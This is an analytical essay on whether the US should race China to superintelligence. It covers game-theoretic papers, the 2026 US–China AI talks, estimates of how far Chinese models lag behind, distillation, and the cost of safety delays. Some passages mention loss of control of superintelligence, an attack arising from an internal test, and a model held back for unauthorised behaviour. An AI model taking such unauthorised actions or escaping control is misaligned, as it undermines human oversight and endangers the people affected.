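*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), published a month before R1 came out, accepts two assumptions that advocates of racing usually make. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a rival with nuclear weapons. The other is that governments know this and act rationally to survive. The paper argues that if both assumptions are true, racing is extremely dangerous, whether the lead is wide or narrow.

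They first discuss the danger of war. If an American project could soon make China's nuclear weapons useless, Chinese leaders might see it as a threat to their country's survival and attack its data centres before it was finished. Chinese leaders might use cyberattacks or conventional missiles, hoping to keep the conflict limited.

Katzke and Futerman find only three ways for the US to race without much risk of a Chinese attack. China might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then it would not be racing. The US might keep its progress secret, but the buildings, power use and supply chains would be very hard to hide. Or China might have less reason to attack because it thought it could still win, but then the race would be so close that the safety buffer "would be completely absent".

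This is a serious problem for anyone who wants a wide lead to use part of it for safety, because a lead long enough to include a comfortable buffer may also be long enough to frighten the rival into attacking. But the problem arises only if Chinese leaders believe that superintelligence is close and would be decisive. They would also have to think that an attack on American soil could stay limited, which seems a very large gamble. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly started fighting, but players in a game risk much less than governments do.

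The next danger they describe is losing control of the AI, though they don't estimate how likely this is. They point out that a system able to defeat every army would also threaten the country that built it. AI would give a decisive advantage only if it improved too quickly for rivals to keep up, and such fast improvement would leave little time to work out how to control it. In the footrace example, if losing control is as bad as losing the race, a one-in-six chance of losing control cancels the whole benefit of racing for a country with a 90% chance of beating its rival.

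Finally, the few people who controlled a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. If an American lead is meant to protect democracy, that concentration of power could defeat its purpose even if the US won the race and the AI did exactly what it was told.

Katzke and Futerman object to a race for superintelligence. They do not object to the US trying to stay ahead in technology generally, which they say need not include such a race.

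### When holding back pays

*The Manhattan Trap* describes the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a country gains nothing by racing alone, because the technology is dangerous even for a winner.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reach the same conclusion in four steps. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They start with the payoffs that a supporter of racing might assume and change one of them at each step:

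| Payoff to a country if | neither races | only it races | both race | only its rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The racer's view is right | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race is also very dangerous | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Winning may not bring dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation also reduces the risks | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The second row shows how a race affects safety. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities also lose much of their value if competition keeps every developer from stopping when a model fails them. And even completely solving the technical problem of controlling AI would not prevent a war over it or its misuse.

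Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a country might have to be far ahead of its rivals to dominate them. A very fast burst of progress could produce a gap that large, but it would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI. If they did, no country would dominate.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that only the order of the numbers matters. That order matches a trust dilemma only in the last row, where the value of neither country racing rises from 3 to 5. They raise it on the grounds that cooperation would make AI safer, which assumes that the cooperation works. Even then, a country that expects its rival to race does better by racing, which gets it 1, than by holding back, which gets it 0.

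So a country does better by holding back if it is confident enough that its rival will too. With the payoffs in the last row, the chance of that has to be above one in three. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman use example payoffs of 10 if neither races, 2 for racing alone, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. With those payoffs, the chance only has to be above one in nine. They infer that checks on compliance "could be far from perfect".

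The 11% figure depends on assigning a value of 0 to the country that holds back alone, which makes being left behind only slightly worse than a mutual race. Supporters of racing think being left behind would be a catastrophe. If its value is −100 instead, the required confidence rises from 11% to 93%. If a mutual race is also nearly as bad, at −90, the required confidence falls to about 56%. Much of the disagreement is about whether losing to China is far worse than a race that might end in war or in nobody controlling AI.

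### Giving the rival a reason

Both papers treat China's behaviour as something the US can influence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wrote in July 2025 that the two countries were not yet racing to AGI, because governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing the weights of many frontier models. They warned that the US might cause a race by acting as though one had started. Katzke and Futerman noted that Amodei, in his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, wrote of democracies achieving "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese official could easily read this as a statement of the US lead's purpose.

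A rival that falls behind can also steal from the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention a five-level security scale on which only the top level protects against a determined effort by a well-resourced state. Experts generally put AI companies at level two or three, and moving up to four or five would take longer than a few months. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs in great secrecy, leaked key information to the Soviet Union. *The Manhattan Trap* presents this as a dilemma for the US, because China keeps pace if its spying works and has more reason to attack if it doesn't.

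But theft is weaker evidence against racing than it seems. American models are worth stealing for commercial reasons alone, so China would presumably keep trying to steal them if the US slowed down. The argument from sabotage depends more directly on the race, because sabotage could start a war, and a country is unlikely to risk that merely to save on research.

Some strategists want to use the threat of sabotage as a deterrent. Under a proposal called mutual assured AI malfunction, each country would refrain from building superintelligence because it expected the others to sabotage the project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might gain some time, but they doubt it would last, since better algorithms would eventually let a country do without huge data centres that others can see and attack. A government could also fire on a data centre by mistake. Tension over AI could make other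 disputes more dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

### Chinese reactions in September 2026

Chinese state media did treat the American call to slow down as an attempt to keep China behind. The Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, published two long articles on it within a week of Amodei's September essay. The first, by Qi, quoted the trade researcher Zhou Mi as saying that Americans assume other countries "will do to them what they would do to others". Two days later, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) quoted Zhang Xiaorong, who directs a technology institute in Beijing, calling the plan a way to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Liu Dian of Fudan University added that compulsory audits and safety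 tests would slow latecomers more than leaders.

The newspaper also accused Anthropic of not acting on its own advice, citing the company's recent deals for computing power, including $35 billion with Lambda and $45 billion with Nscale. Buying computing power is compatible with pacing if the company uses it to serve customers, but outsiders can't easily tell how the company uses it.

Asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese advantage would threaten US security, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper efforts to govern AI globally.

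Articles in a party newspaper's English edition are much better evidence of what China wants foreigners to hear than of what its leaders think. Still, the accusation has some basis, because Amodei did ask China to accept limits on its pace while asking Washington to keep China short of chips. A Chinese leader who took both requests at face value would conclude that China was being asked to stay in second place permanently. None of the analysts in the two articles suggested that Chinese companies should slow down, so the articles also support the American worry that China would not slow down if the US did.

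### Who would enforce an agreement

Amodei's doubts about treaties apply here too, since nobody can force states to keep their promises. Katzke and Futerman answer that two states in a trust dilemma need no enforcer, because neither would want to break the agreement while it believed the other was keeping it. The agreement then depends on each country being able to verify what the other is doing.

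Verification has a poor record. *The Manhattan Trap* cites research by political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman on why arms control is so rare. They found that inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often reveal too much about a country's defences. Treaties have the best chance when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones and when the technology hasn't spread through the economy. Katzke and Futerman admit that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody would yet depend on the result.

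That seems less likely now than in 2024. Frontier companies sell each generation of models to customers and use it to help build the next, and they can switch chips between the two uses. A satellite can find a data centre, but it can't show whether the chips are running a model for customers or training a new one. Inspectors would have to look inside, where they could see the companies' secrets.

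Goldstein and Salib offer New START, the US-Russian treaty on nuclear weapons, as proof that rivals can monitor each other. They concede that its monitoring broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine. The example therefore supports both sides, since the monitoring worked for years and then failed when relations got worse.

Enforcement is weaker still. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that few people have made concrete proposals for it, and suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point. The US already withholds its best chips from China, so it has less left to threaten it with. The US could offer to relax those controls in return for inspections, but it would then be giving up the measure Amodei most wants to keep.

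None of these writers argues that the US should stop while China continues. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. In the footrace table, stopping while the rival races is the worst result. Smaller steps, such as delaying a release, are less risky.

### Whether a lead helps to get an agreement

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic, in its *2028* paper, expect China to be more willing to agree on safety when the US is far ahead. Goldstein and Salib think agreement is most likely when the two countries are level. The footrace numbers suggest that each side is right about one part of the problem.

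Whatever the odds, the winner of a race gains 100 and the loser loses 300. Together they lose 200, so a deal could always leave both better off. When the two countries are level, each does better if both stop. If the US has a 90% chance of winning, it expects to gain 60 from racing and China expects to lose 260. The US would then reject an equal deal, but both could accept an unequal one worth, say, 80 to the US and −80 to China. So a wide lead doesn't rule out agreement, and it gives the weaker side a strong reason to accept poor terms.

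But China would have to trust the US to keep its side of the deal. Aschenbrenner wanted the US to promise not to interfere in China's affairs, but a country with a decisive advantage could break that promise with little fear of punishment. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a preventive war especially plausible when a country can't credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others. Promises between equals are easier to believe because each side can retaliate, though each also has more to gain from a few months of secret cheating.

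### The talks of September and November 2026

The two governments began discussing AI that autumn as part of their trade negotiations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry announced the first such dialogue on September 24, while Xi was visiting Washington. After the visit, each government published its own list of results.

Both lists include a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. In the list published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), these share the seventh item, which does not limit how fast either country may develop AI or require either to test it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which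 incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs at the summit, but quoted analysts who valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This would go further than the September agreement, but the claim rests on Bessent's interview. Xinhua's account, republished in Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), doesn't mention it. In that account, Xi calls for more coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain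 under human control, and Trump lists "super intelligence" with farm products and energy as areas for cooperation.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reported an agreement on basic safety rules, but gave no details. On the same day, Trump said the US opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

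Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened the limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. The meeting still went ahead, so pressure on China did not prevent talks, but it is not yet clear whether such pressure will make a deeper agreement harder. Analysts told CNA (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026) that the new limits could strain the improved relationship.

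These contacts could support either theory. Bessent said in June that China was willing to talk only because the US was ahead, whereas Berkowitz read the September agreement as an admission that China had become serious competition. The US was about seven months ahead in capability and had perhaps nine times as much compute, so the two countries were not at parity, but the US lead was shorter than the one to two years Anthropic hoped for. The talks also followed the Hugging Face incident and the American industry's call to slow down, so a shared fear of accidents may have mattered more than who was ahead.

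The United States and China were able to agree that autumn on promises they can keep while developing AI as fast as they like. A hotline requires no concession from a leader that wants to keep its whole lead or from a follower that refuses to accept second place. If American companies had slowed down, no published agreement would have obliged Chinese companies to do the same.

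## How far behind Chinese models are

Without an agreement to hold Chinese developers back, the room for an American delay depends partly on how far behind they are. Epoch AI found that Chinese models lagged by an average of seven months from 2023 to 2025, with lags ranging from four to 14 months.

### From scores to months

Researchers measure a capability lag by counting the months between an American model first reaching a certain score on a test and a Chinese model matching it. One test covers only a few skills, so Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For example, OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and no Chinese model beat its score on the index until May 2024, a lag of 14 months.

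In mid-December 2025, the best Chinese score was 145.3, which Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had reached in September. The best American score had been 144.0 in late March and rose to 146.8 on April 16, when OpenAI released o3. Chinese developers were therefore about where American ones had been eight months earlier, just before o3.

CAISI (2026), the US government's testing centre, measures models' ability with a method from school exams, treating models as students and tasks as questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). CAISI finds the values that best fit the results, then puts ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten.

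In April 2026, DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

### The lag since R1

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and Mowshowitz's *On Kimi K3* give later estimates. GLM-5.2 is from Z.ai, formerly Zhipu AI, and Kimi K3 is Moonshot's July 2026 model.

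| Date | Chinese model | Comparable US model | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | first to beat GPT-4 | GPT-4 (March 2023) | 14 months | Epoch AI |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | best models of September 2024 | 4 months | METR |
| December 2025 | Qwen3-Max | just below o3 (April 2025) | 8 months | Epoch AI |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 8 months | CAISI |
| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months | CAISI |
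| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | overall judgement | at least 4, probably 6 | Mowshowitz |

The rows use different tests, so a difference of a month or two between them means little. But Epoch AI's scores cover all of 2025 and show the gap widening after R1. R1 scored 139.3, about three points below the 142.7 for o1, the best American model on sale at the time. In December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was almost nine points ahead of Qwen3-Max.

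Most of the gap opened in the second half of the year. The best Chinese score stayed at 145.3 from July to December, while the best American score rose from 147.4 to 154.0. CAISI saw the same slowdown in its own tests. It rated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1 from August.

The gap seems to have narrowed again in the first half of 2026, when CAISI's estimate fell from eight months to six. Other estimates were similar. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese models were behind by "several months or more", and Anthropic estimated in May that the gap was at least several months. In July, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra said that six to nine months was "kind of an average" (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls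 for extending lead*).

Kimi K3 came out the next day and ranked so well that some observers thought the US lead had almost gone. Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks", after starting at three years or more in late 2022 by some experts' estimates. Chow's newspaper belongs to Alibaba, which had also just released a strong model. On Arena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, K3 beat the best models of Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding, which means building what users see on a website. In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By that ranking, Moonshot was little more than a month behind Anthropic. scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to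 the US Frontier?*, noted that K3 also came third on an index from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

The evidence from autumn 2026 is thinner and mixed. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

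Ahmed's figure is a warning about what may happen, not a measurement of the lag, and the other figure is a percentage, which can't be converted into months without knowing the tests. On three mathematics tests that CAISI used, GLM-5.2 was on average about one percentage point behind GPT-5.5, because both models answered nearly everything correctly. On a test of rewriting whole programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 was 36 points behind. Six months is a reasonable estimate of the lag for the middle of 2026, and there is no strong reason to change it for December.

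### Why the estimates disagree

Developers can tune their models to well-known tests, or report only the tests on which their models do best. DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro suggested that it was about as good as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI's tests put it eight months behind. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results, and two of them used questions that developers could not have trained on.

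On SWE-bench Verified, a public test of fixing bugs in real software, V4 Pro scored 74% and Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, the unpublished program-rewriting test, they scored 44% and 60%. Tuning may explain some of the wider gap on PortBench, but its tasks are also longer, and Chinese models may be worse at long tasks.

The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Qwen3-Max is 139.8 to 153.2. The best American score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out, so that range covers more than 11 months of progress. Most models have narrower ranges, but few are narrow enough to distinguish a five-month lag from a six-month one.

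There is also more than one way to convert a gap in points into months. Epoch AI found that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were on average eight points and four months behind the best closed ones. At 14 points a year, eight points would be almost seven months. The two estimates in months differ because progress comes in jumps. If an American company releases a model eight points better than the previous best, a Chinese model that matched the previous best a day earlier is now eight points behind, but only one day behind in time. Epoch AI's earlier comparison of open and closed models showed a similar gap of seven points and three months.

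### Models that nobody can buy

Most estimates start from the date a company puts a model on sale, but the company may have finished it months earlier. A comparison of models on general sale would have missed the strongest American one, Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a known software weakness into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2, which came out two months after Mythos Preview, scored 21%.

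DeepSeek's V3 gives a rough idea of how much of the US lead release dates hide. It was six months behind by release date but seven to ten months behind by Amodei's training dates, a difference of about one to four months. Chinese developers can also hold back models, which would reduce the hidden part of the lead.

### Different lags for different skills

CAISI found GLM-5.2 six months behind overall but only four months behind in cyberattack skills, where it matched Opus 4.6 from February. The four-month lag is therefore more relevant to a company that wants to delay a model because it could help hackers.

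Kimi K3's abilities were more uneven. It did very well at front-end coding, but *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it far behind the best American models at hacking. According to The Decoder, K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, while the leading American models averaged 76%. Those models gained full control of the target in an average of 20 of 41 tasks, and K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

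Yet K3's lag in hacking may have been no more than five months. K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on the same tests, and GLM-5.2 had already matched a model from February. American models had become much better at hacking since February. Mowshowitz made the same point about AI in general, writing that K3 was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models but that "the months are denser now". K3 finished the simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven. A few months can now separate a model that occasionally breaks into a weakly defended network from one that usually does.

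### Tests and real work

Mowshowitz thought K3 was probably less impressive in practice than on tests. Its published scores came from runs at maximum effort, in which it typically generated much more text than competing models did on similar tests. A developer with few chips can more easily run a model this way for a benchmark than for millions of customers.

Many customers don't need the best model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found Chinese open-weight models in wide use across the American economy, mainly because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. Chan gave the example of Airbnb, whose customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and found V4 Pro cheaper on five of seven tests. A six-month lag matters little for answering customers' emails, though it matters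 a great deal to a company that wants AI to help build its next model.

### How much of the closeness comes from distillation

Chinese developers have stayed within months of American ones with far fewer chips, and US officials mostly attribute this to distillation (training a model on another model's outputs). In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of copying American models on an industrial scale. According to the agencies' joint advisory (2026), the companies had collected billions of tokens (short pieces of text) through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies reportedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used "transfer stations", grey-market go-betweens that hide who is sending the requests.

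The agencies say that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement", and that DeepSeek used it to train both V3 and R1. The claim about R1 contradicts what DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees.

Chhabra said the US could have been "a year to 18 months ahead" if Chinese companies had not distilled its models. He put the actual lead at six to nine months, so by his estimates distillation cut the lead in half. But nobody can observe how Chinese models would have developed without distillation, and Anthropic has a stake in the estimate because it is asking the government to act against companies that copy its products.

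In November, Reuters published the most detailed account of how distillation works in practice, after reviewing more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. The report, carried by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with another OpenAI model, producing 10,750 examples in two languages for training a Qwen model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation appeals to developers short of computing power because they pay for a difficult answer once and can train on it repeatedly.

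A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Chan had similarly told Congress in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent and that Chinese developers have published real innovations, which American researchers recognise. He listed smuggled chips and data centres abroad among the other likely reasons the gap had narrowed.

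Chinese officials have defended the practice. At a meeting in Chengdu in July, they told US officials that distillation was a standard technique in AI development, according to the US official. They said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. China dismissed the American claims after the September advisory, as ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026) reported. The officials are right that the technique is standard, and it is legal and common in other countries too. But OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors, and a company that uses go-betweens to hide its identity presumably knows that.

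There is good evidence that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, but much weaker evidence that this is the main reason they are close behind. The agencies say the companies were already distilling them in late 2024, yet the gap widened during 2025. Distillation also can't easily explain how K3 beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models at front-end coding. It probably shortens the lag by some months, and Chhabra's estimate of a half seems more like an upper limit than a middle value.

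A developer that relies on distillation will find it easier to follow competitors than to overtake them, because it needs a better model to learn from. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other companies' breakthroughs.

### Whether R1 was an exception

Amodei thought R1 had come close to American models because reinforcement learning was new and cheap, and he expected the gap to widen again. He was right for the rest of 2025, when DeepSeek's lag grew from about four months to eight. Its V3.2, released in December, scored about as well on Epoch AI's index as the best American model of late March.

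His explanation fits 2026 less well. By then reinforcement learning was neither new nor cheap, but Chinese developers still reduced the overall lag to about six months, and the lag in hacking to about four. R1 came unusually close to US models, and people who expected China to catch up soon afterwards were wrong. But the usual lag was only a few months longer than R1's, so the US lead left little time for safety delays even if R1 is set aside.

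## How much of the lead a delay would use up

If each month of delay uses up a month of the lead, it seems that American developers with a lead of six or seven months could delay for a few months at most. The calculation for the imaginary company with the finished model used that rate. But it assumed that American progress stops completely and Chinese progress carries on exactly as before, and neither is likely.

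### The remaining lead

A simple formula, meant only as an illustration, allows for both:

remaining lead = L − D × (1 − p)

Here L is the lead in months, D is the number of months of progress that the leader gives up, and p is the share of the follower's progress that stops when the leader's does. If Chinese developers would advance just as fast without new American work to learn from, p is 0 and each month given up shortens the lead by a month. If they would make no progress without it, p is 1 and the delay doesn't shorten the lead.

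| Lead (months) | Progress given up (months) | Left if p = 0 | Left if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 6 | 18 | 21 |
| 7 | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 7 | 12 | −5 | 1 |

The 24-month lead is a hypothetical that Amodei described to ChinaTalk in 2025. Seven months is the average lag that Epoch AI measured. In the third row, developers work at half speed for six months and lose three months of progress. This slowdown is closer to what Amodei proposed in September 2026 than a full stop would be. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

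The last row shows the low end of his "extra year or two". The US would need p to be above 42% to stay ahead after giving up one year, and above 71% after giving up two.

### What followers learn from the leader

Nobody has measured p, but it depends on how much Chinese developers learn from American ones. They can learn from published methods, distillation and stolen secrets.

Even a vague public description can help other developers. After OpenAI announced o1, they all knew that reinforcement learning could produce a strong reasoning model, so they no longer had to wonder whether the idea was worth the chips. American companies now publish less, and they seem to think that small details matter. When METR studied Anthropic's research in autumn 2026, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at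 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also had commercial reasons for secrecy, so this is only weak evidence that p is high.

Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra estimated that distillation had shortened the US lead by six to nine months as of July 2026. US agencies say Chinese companies had been distilling American models since at least late 2024, about 20 months earlier. If Chinese developers made about 20 months of progress in that time, distillation supplied roughly 30 to 45% of it. Chhabra's estimate is probably too high, for the reasons given earlier, but published methods and theft would add something to the total. A p of 0.3 to 0.5 is therefore plausible, while 0.7 is hard to justify.

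Theft can also reduce L directly. A spy who copies a finished model wipes out months of lead in a day, which is why Parrack calls the US lead "functionally illusory" if China can take it that way. He expects pacing to give companies more time for security, which could protect the lead, though they would probably need help to keep out a determined state. Suppose a theft would shorten the US lead by five months, and a slowdown that gives up two months of progress cuts the chance of a theft from 50% to 10%. On average, the slowdown saves two months of lead (40% of five), which offsets the two months given up even if p is 0. These numbers are invented, and the slowdown would save nothing if companies didn't use it to improve security.

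The formula also leaves out timing. For example, a Chinese developer that only copies might always reach the American level seven months later. If American developers stop for six months, it has seven months of existing work to copy, so it continues at full speed and gets to within one month of them. It runs out of work to copy a month after they restart, and is then stuck for six months. By the end of that time, the American lead is back to seven months. So p is 0 during the delay and 1 in the long run.

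Real Chinese developers also do their own research, so the US would not regain the whole lead. But the example suggests that anyone planning a short delay should assume p is close to 0, because a follower can keep learning from existing American models for some time. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' argument that China would slow down too is stronger for a slowdown of a year or more. It offers little reassurance to someone who believes, as Aschenbrenner did, that a few months of near-equality could decide the outcome.

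The value of p could even be negative. If the Chinese government saw a chance to overtake the US and responded by putting much more money and computing power into AI, each month of American delay would use up more than a month of the lead.

### Holding back a finished model

D can be close to zero for a release delay, because research continues. Anthropic's staff routinely work with models that the public can't use. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR therefore found it useful to know when most Anthropic employees got access to each model, including models the company never released.

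Delaying a model's release may even leave more chips for research. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that demand for OpenAI's Astra strained the company's computing power so much that it temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Delaying Astra's release would have left some of that computing power free, though customers would have kept using older models.

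The delay also hinders distillation. If a Chinese developer gets 30% of its progress from distilling the newest American models, a two-month release delay sets it back by up to 0.6 months, or about 18 days. The actual setback would be smaller, since the developer could keep distilling older models.

A release delay would make the US lead look shorter, because most estimates of the lag count from release dates. If safety testing delays an American model by two months and a Chinese rival still matches it on the day it otherwise would have, the measured lag falls from seven months to five. Someone relying on that figure could conclude that the testing had shortened the US lead by two months, even though the research behind the model was as far ahead as before.

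However, a release delay protects only people outside the company. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that the risks of developing and testing models internally also grow as models become more capable. Delaying a release could not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which came out of an internal test. So the kind of delay that uses up the least of the lead does not address these internal risks, which are one reason people want a lead.

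### When each month brings more progress

The amount of progress a lab makes in a month can change. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks, from August to October 2026, and interviewed around 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that a program or another model can grade. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's finding that the company had made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the two years before.

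The estimate is uncertain, and Brinsa reports that METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores gave 1.9, but other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. A slow period at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later increase look larger. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. That may be a better guide to the American lead, which depends on more than one company.

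METR's best guess was that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up by October. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and now tried far more of them. METR was more confident in ruling out faster growth in the computing power used for training as a cause. It found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

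If progress is twice as fast, a seven-month lead represents as much new capability as a 14-month lead did before, and a one-month delay gives up as much as a two-month delay did. If Chinese developers have sped up by the same factor, the two effects cancel and the formula gives the same number of months as before. If they haven't sped up, a delay uses up less of the lead. During a six-month halt, they would make only three months' worth of progress at the new American pace, which would reduce a seven-month lead to four months even if they learned nothing from American work.

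METR studied only Anthropic, but the lag estimates suggest that Chinese developers have been speeding up too. In December 2025, the best Chinese models matched American models from April 2025. By June 2026, they matched one from December 2025, which is eight months of American progress in six months. The exact ratio is unreliable because the two comparisons use different tests and a single good model can shift either of them, but there is no sign that Chinese developers were falling behind.

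Faster progress also means that the same amount of testing takes up a larger share of the time between generations of models. Suppose a company spends two months testing each generation. That is a third of the time if a new generation arrives every six months, but two-thirds if one arrives every three months. At the faster pace, a company that waits for the results before it starts the next generation has only a month left to build it. AI may speed up the tests as well, but a person still has to decide whether the results are good enough.

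### What tests and pauses have cost so far

Safety testing has delayed some releases by weeks and others by months. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and safety work. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. *Path to Astra* describes the further evaluations and safeguards that preceded the model's release, and Siddiqui shows that it was on the market by September 11. The extra work therefore took at most five weeks, even though Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed in its highest danger category.

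Later that month, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour.

OpenAI's pauses in training were short too. Smaller training runs, other research and product work continued during the two-week summer pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of the most capable models, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. If all of OpenAI's research had stopped for the combined 25 days, the company would have lost a little under a month of its lead at p = 0.

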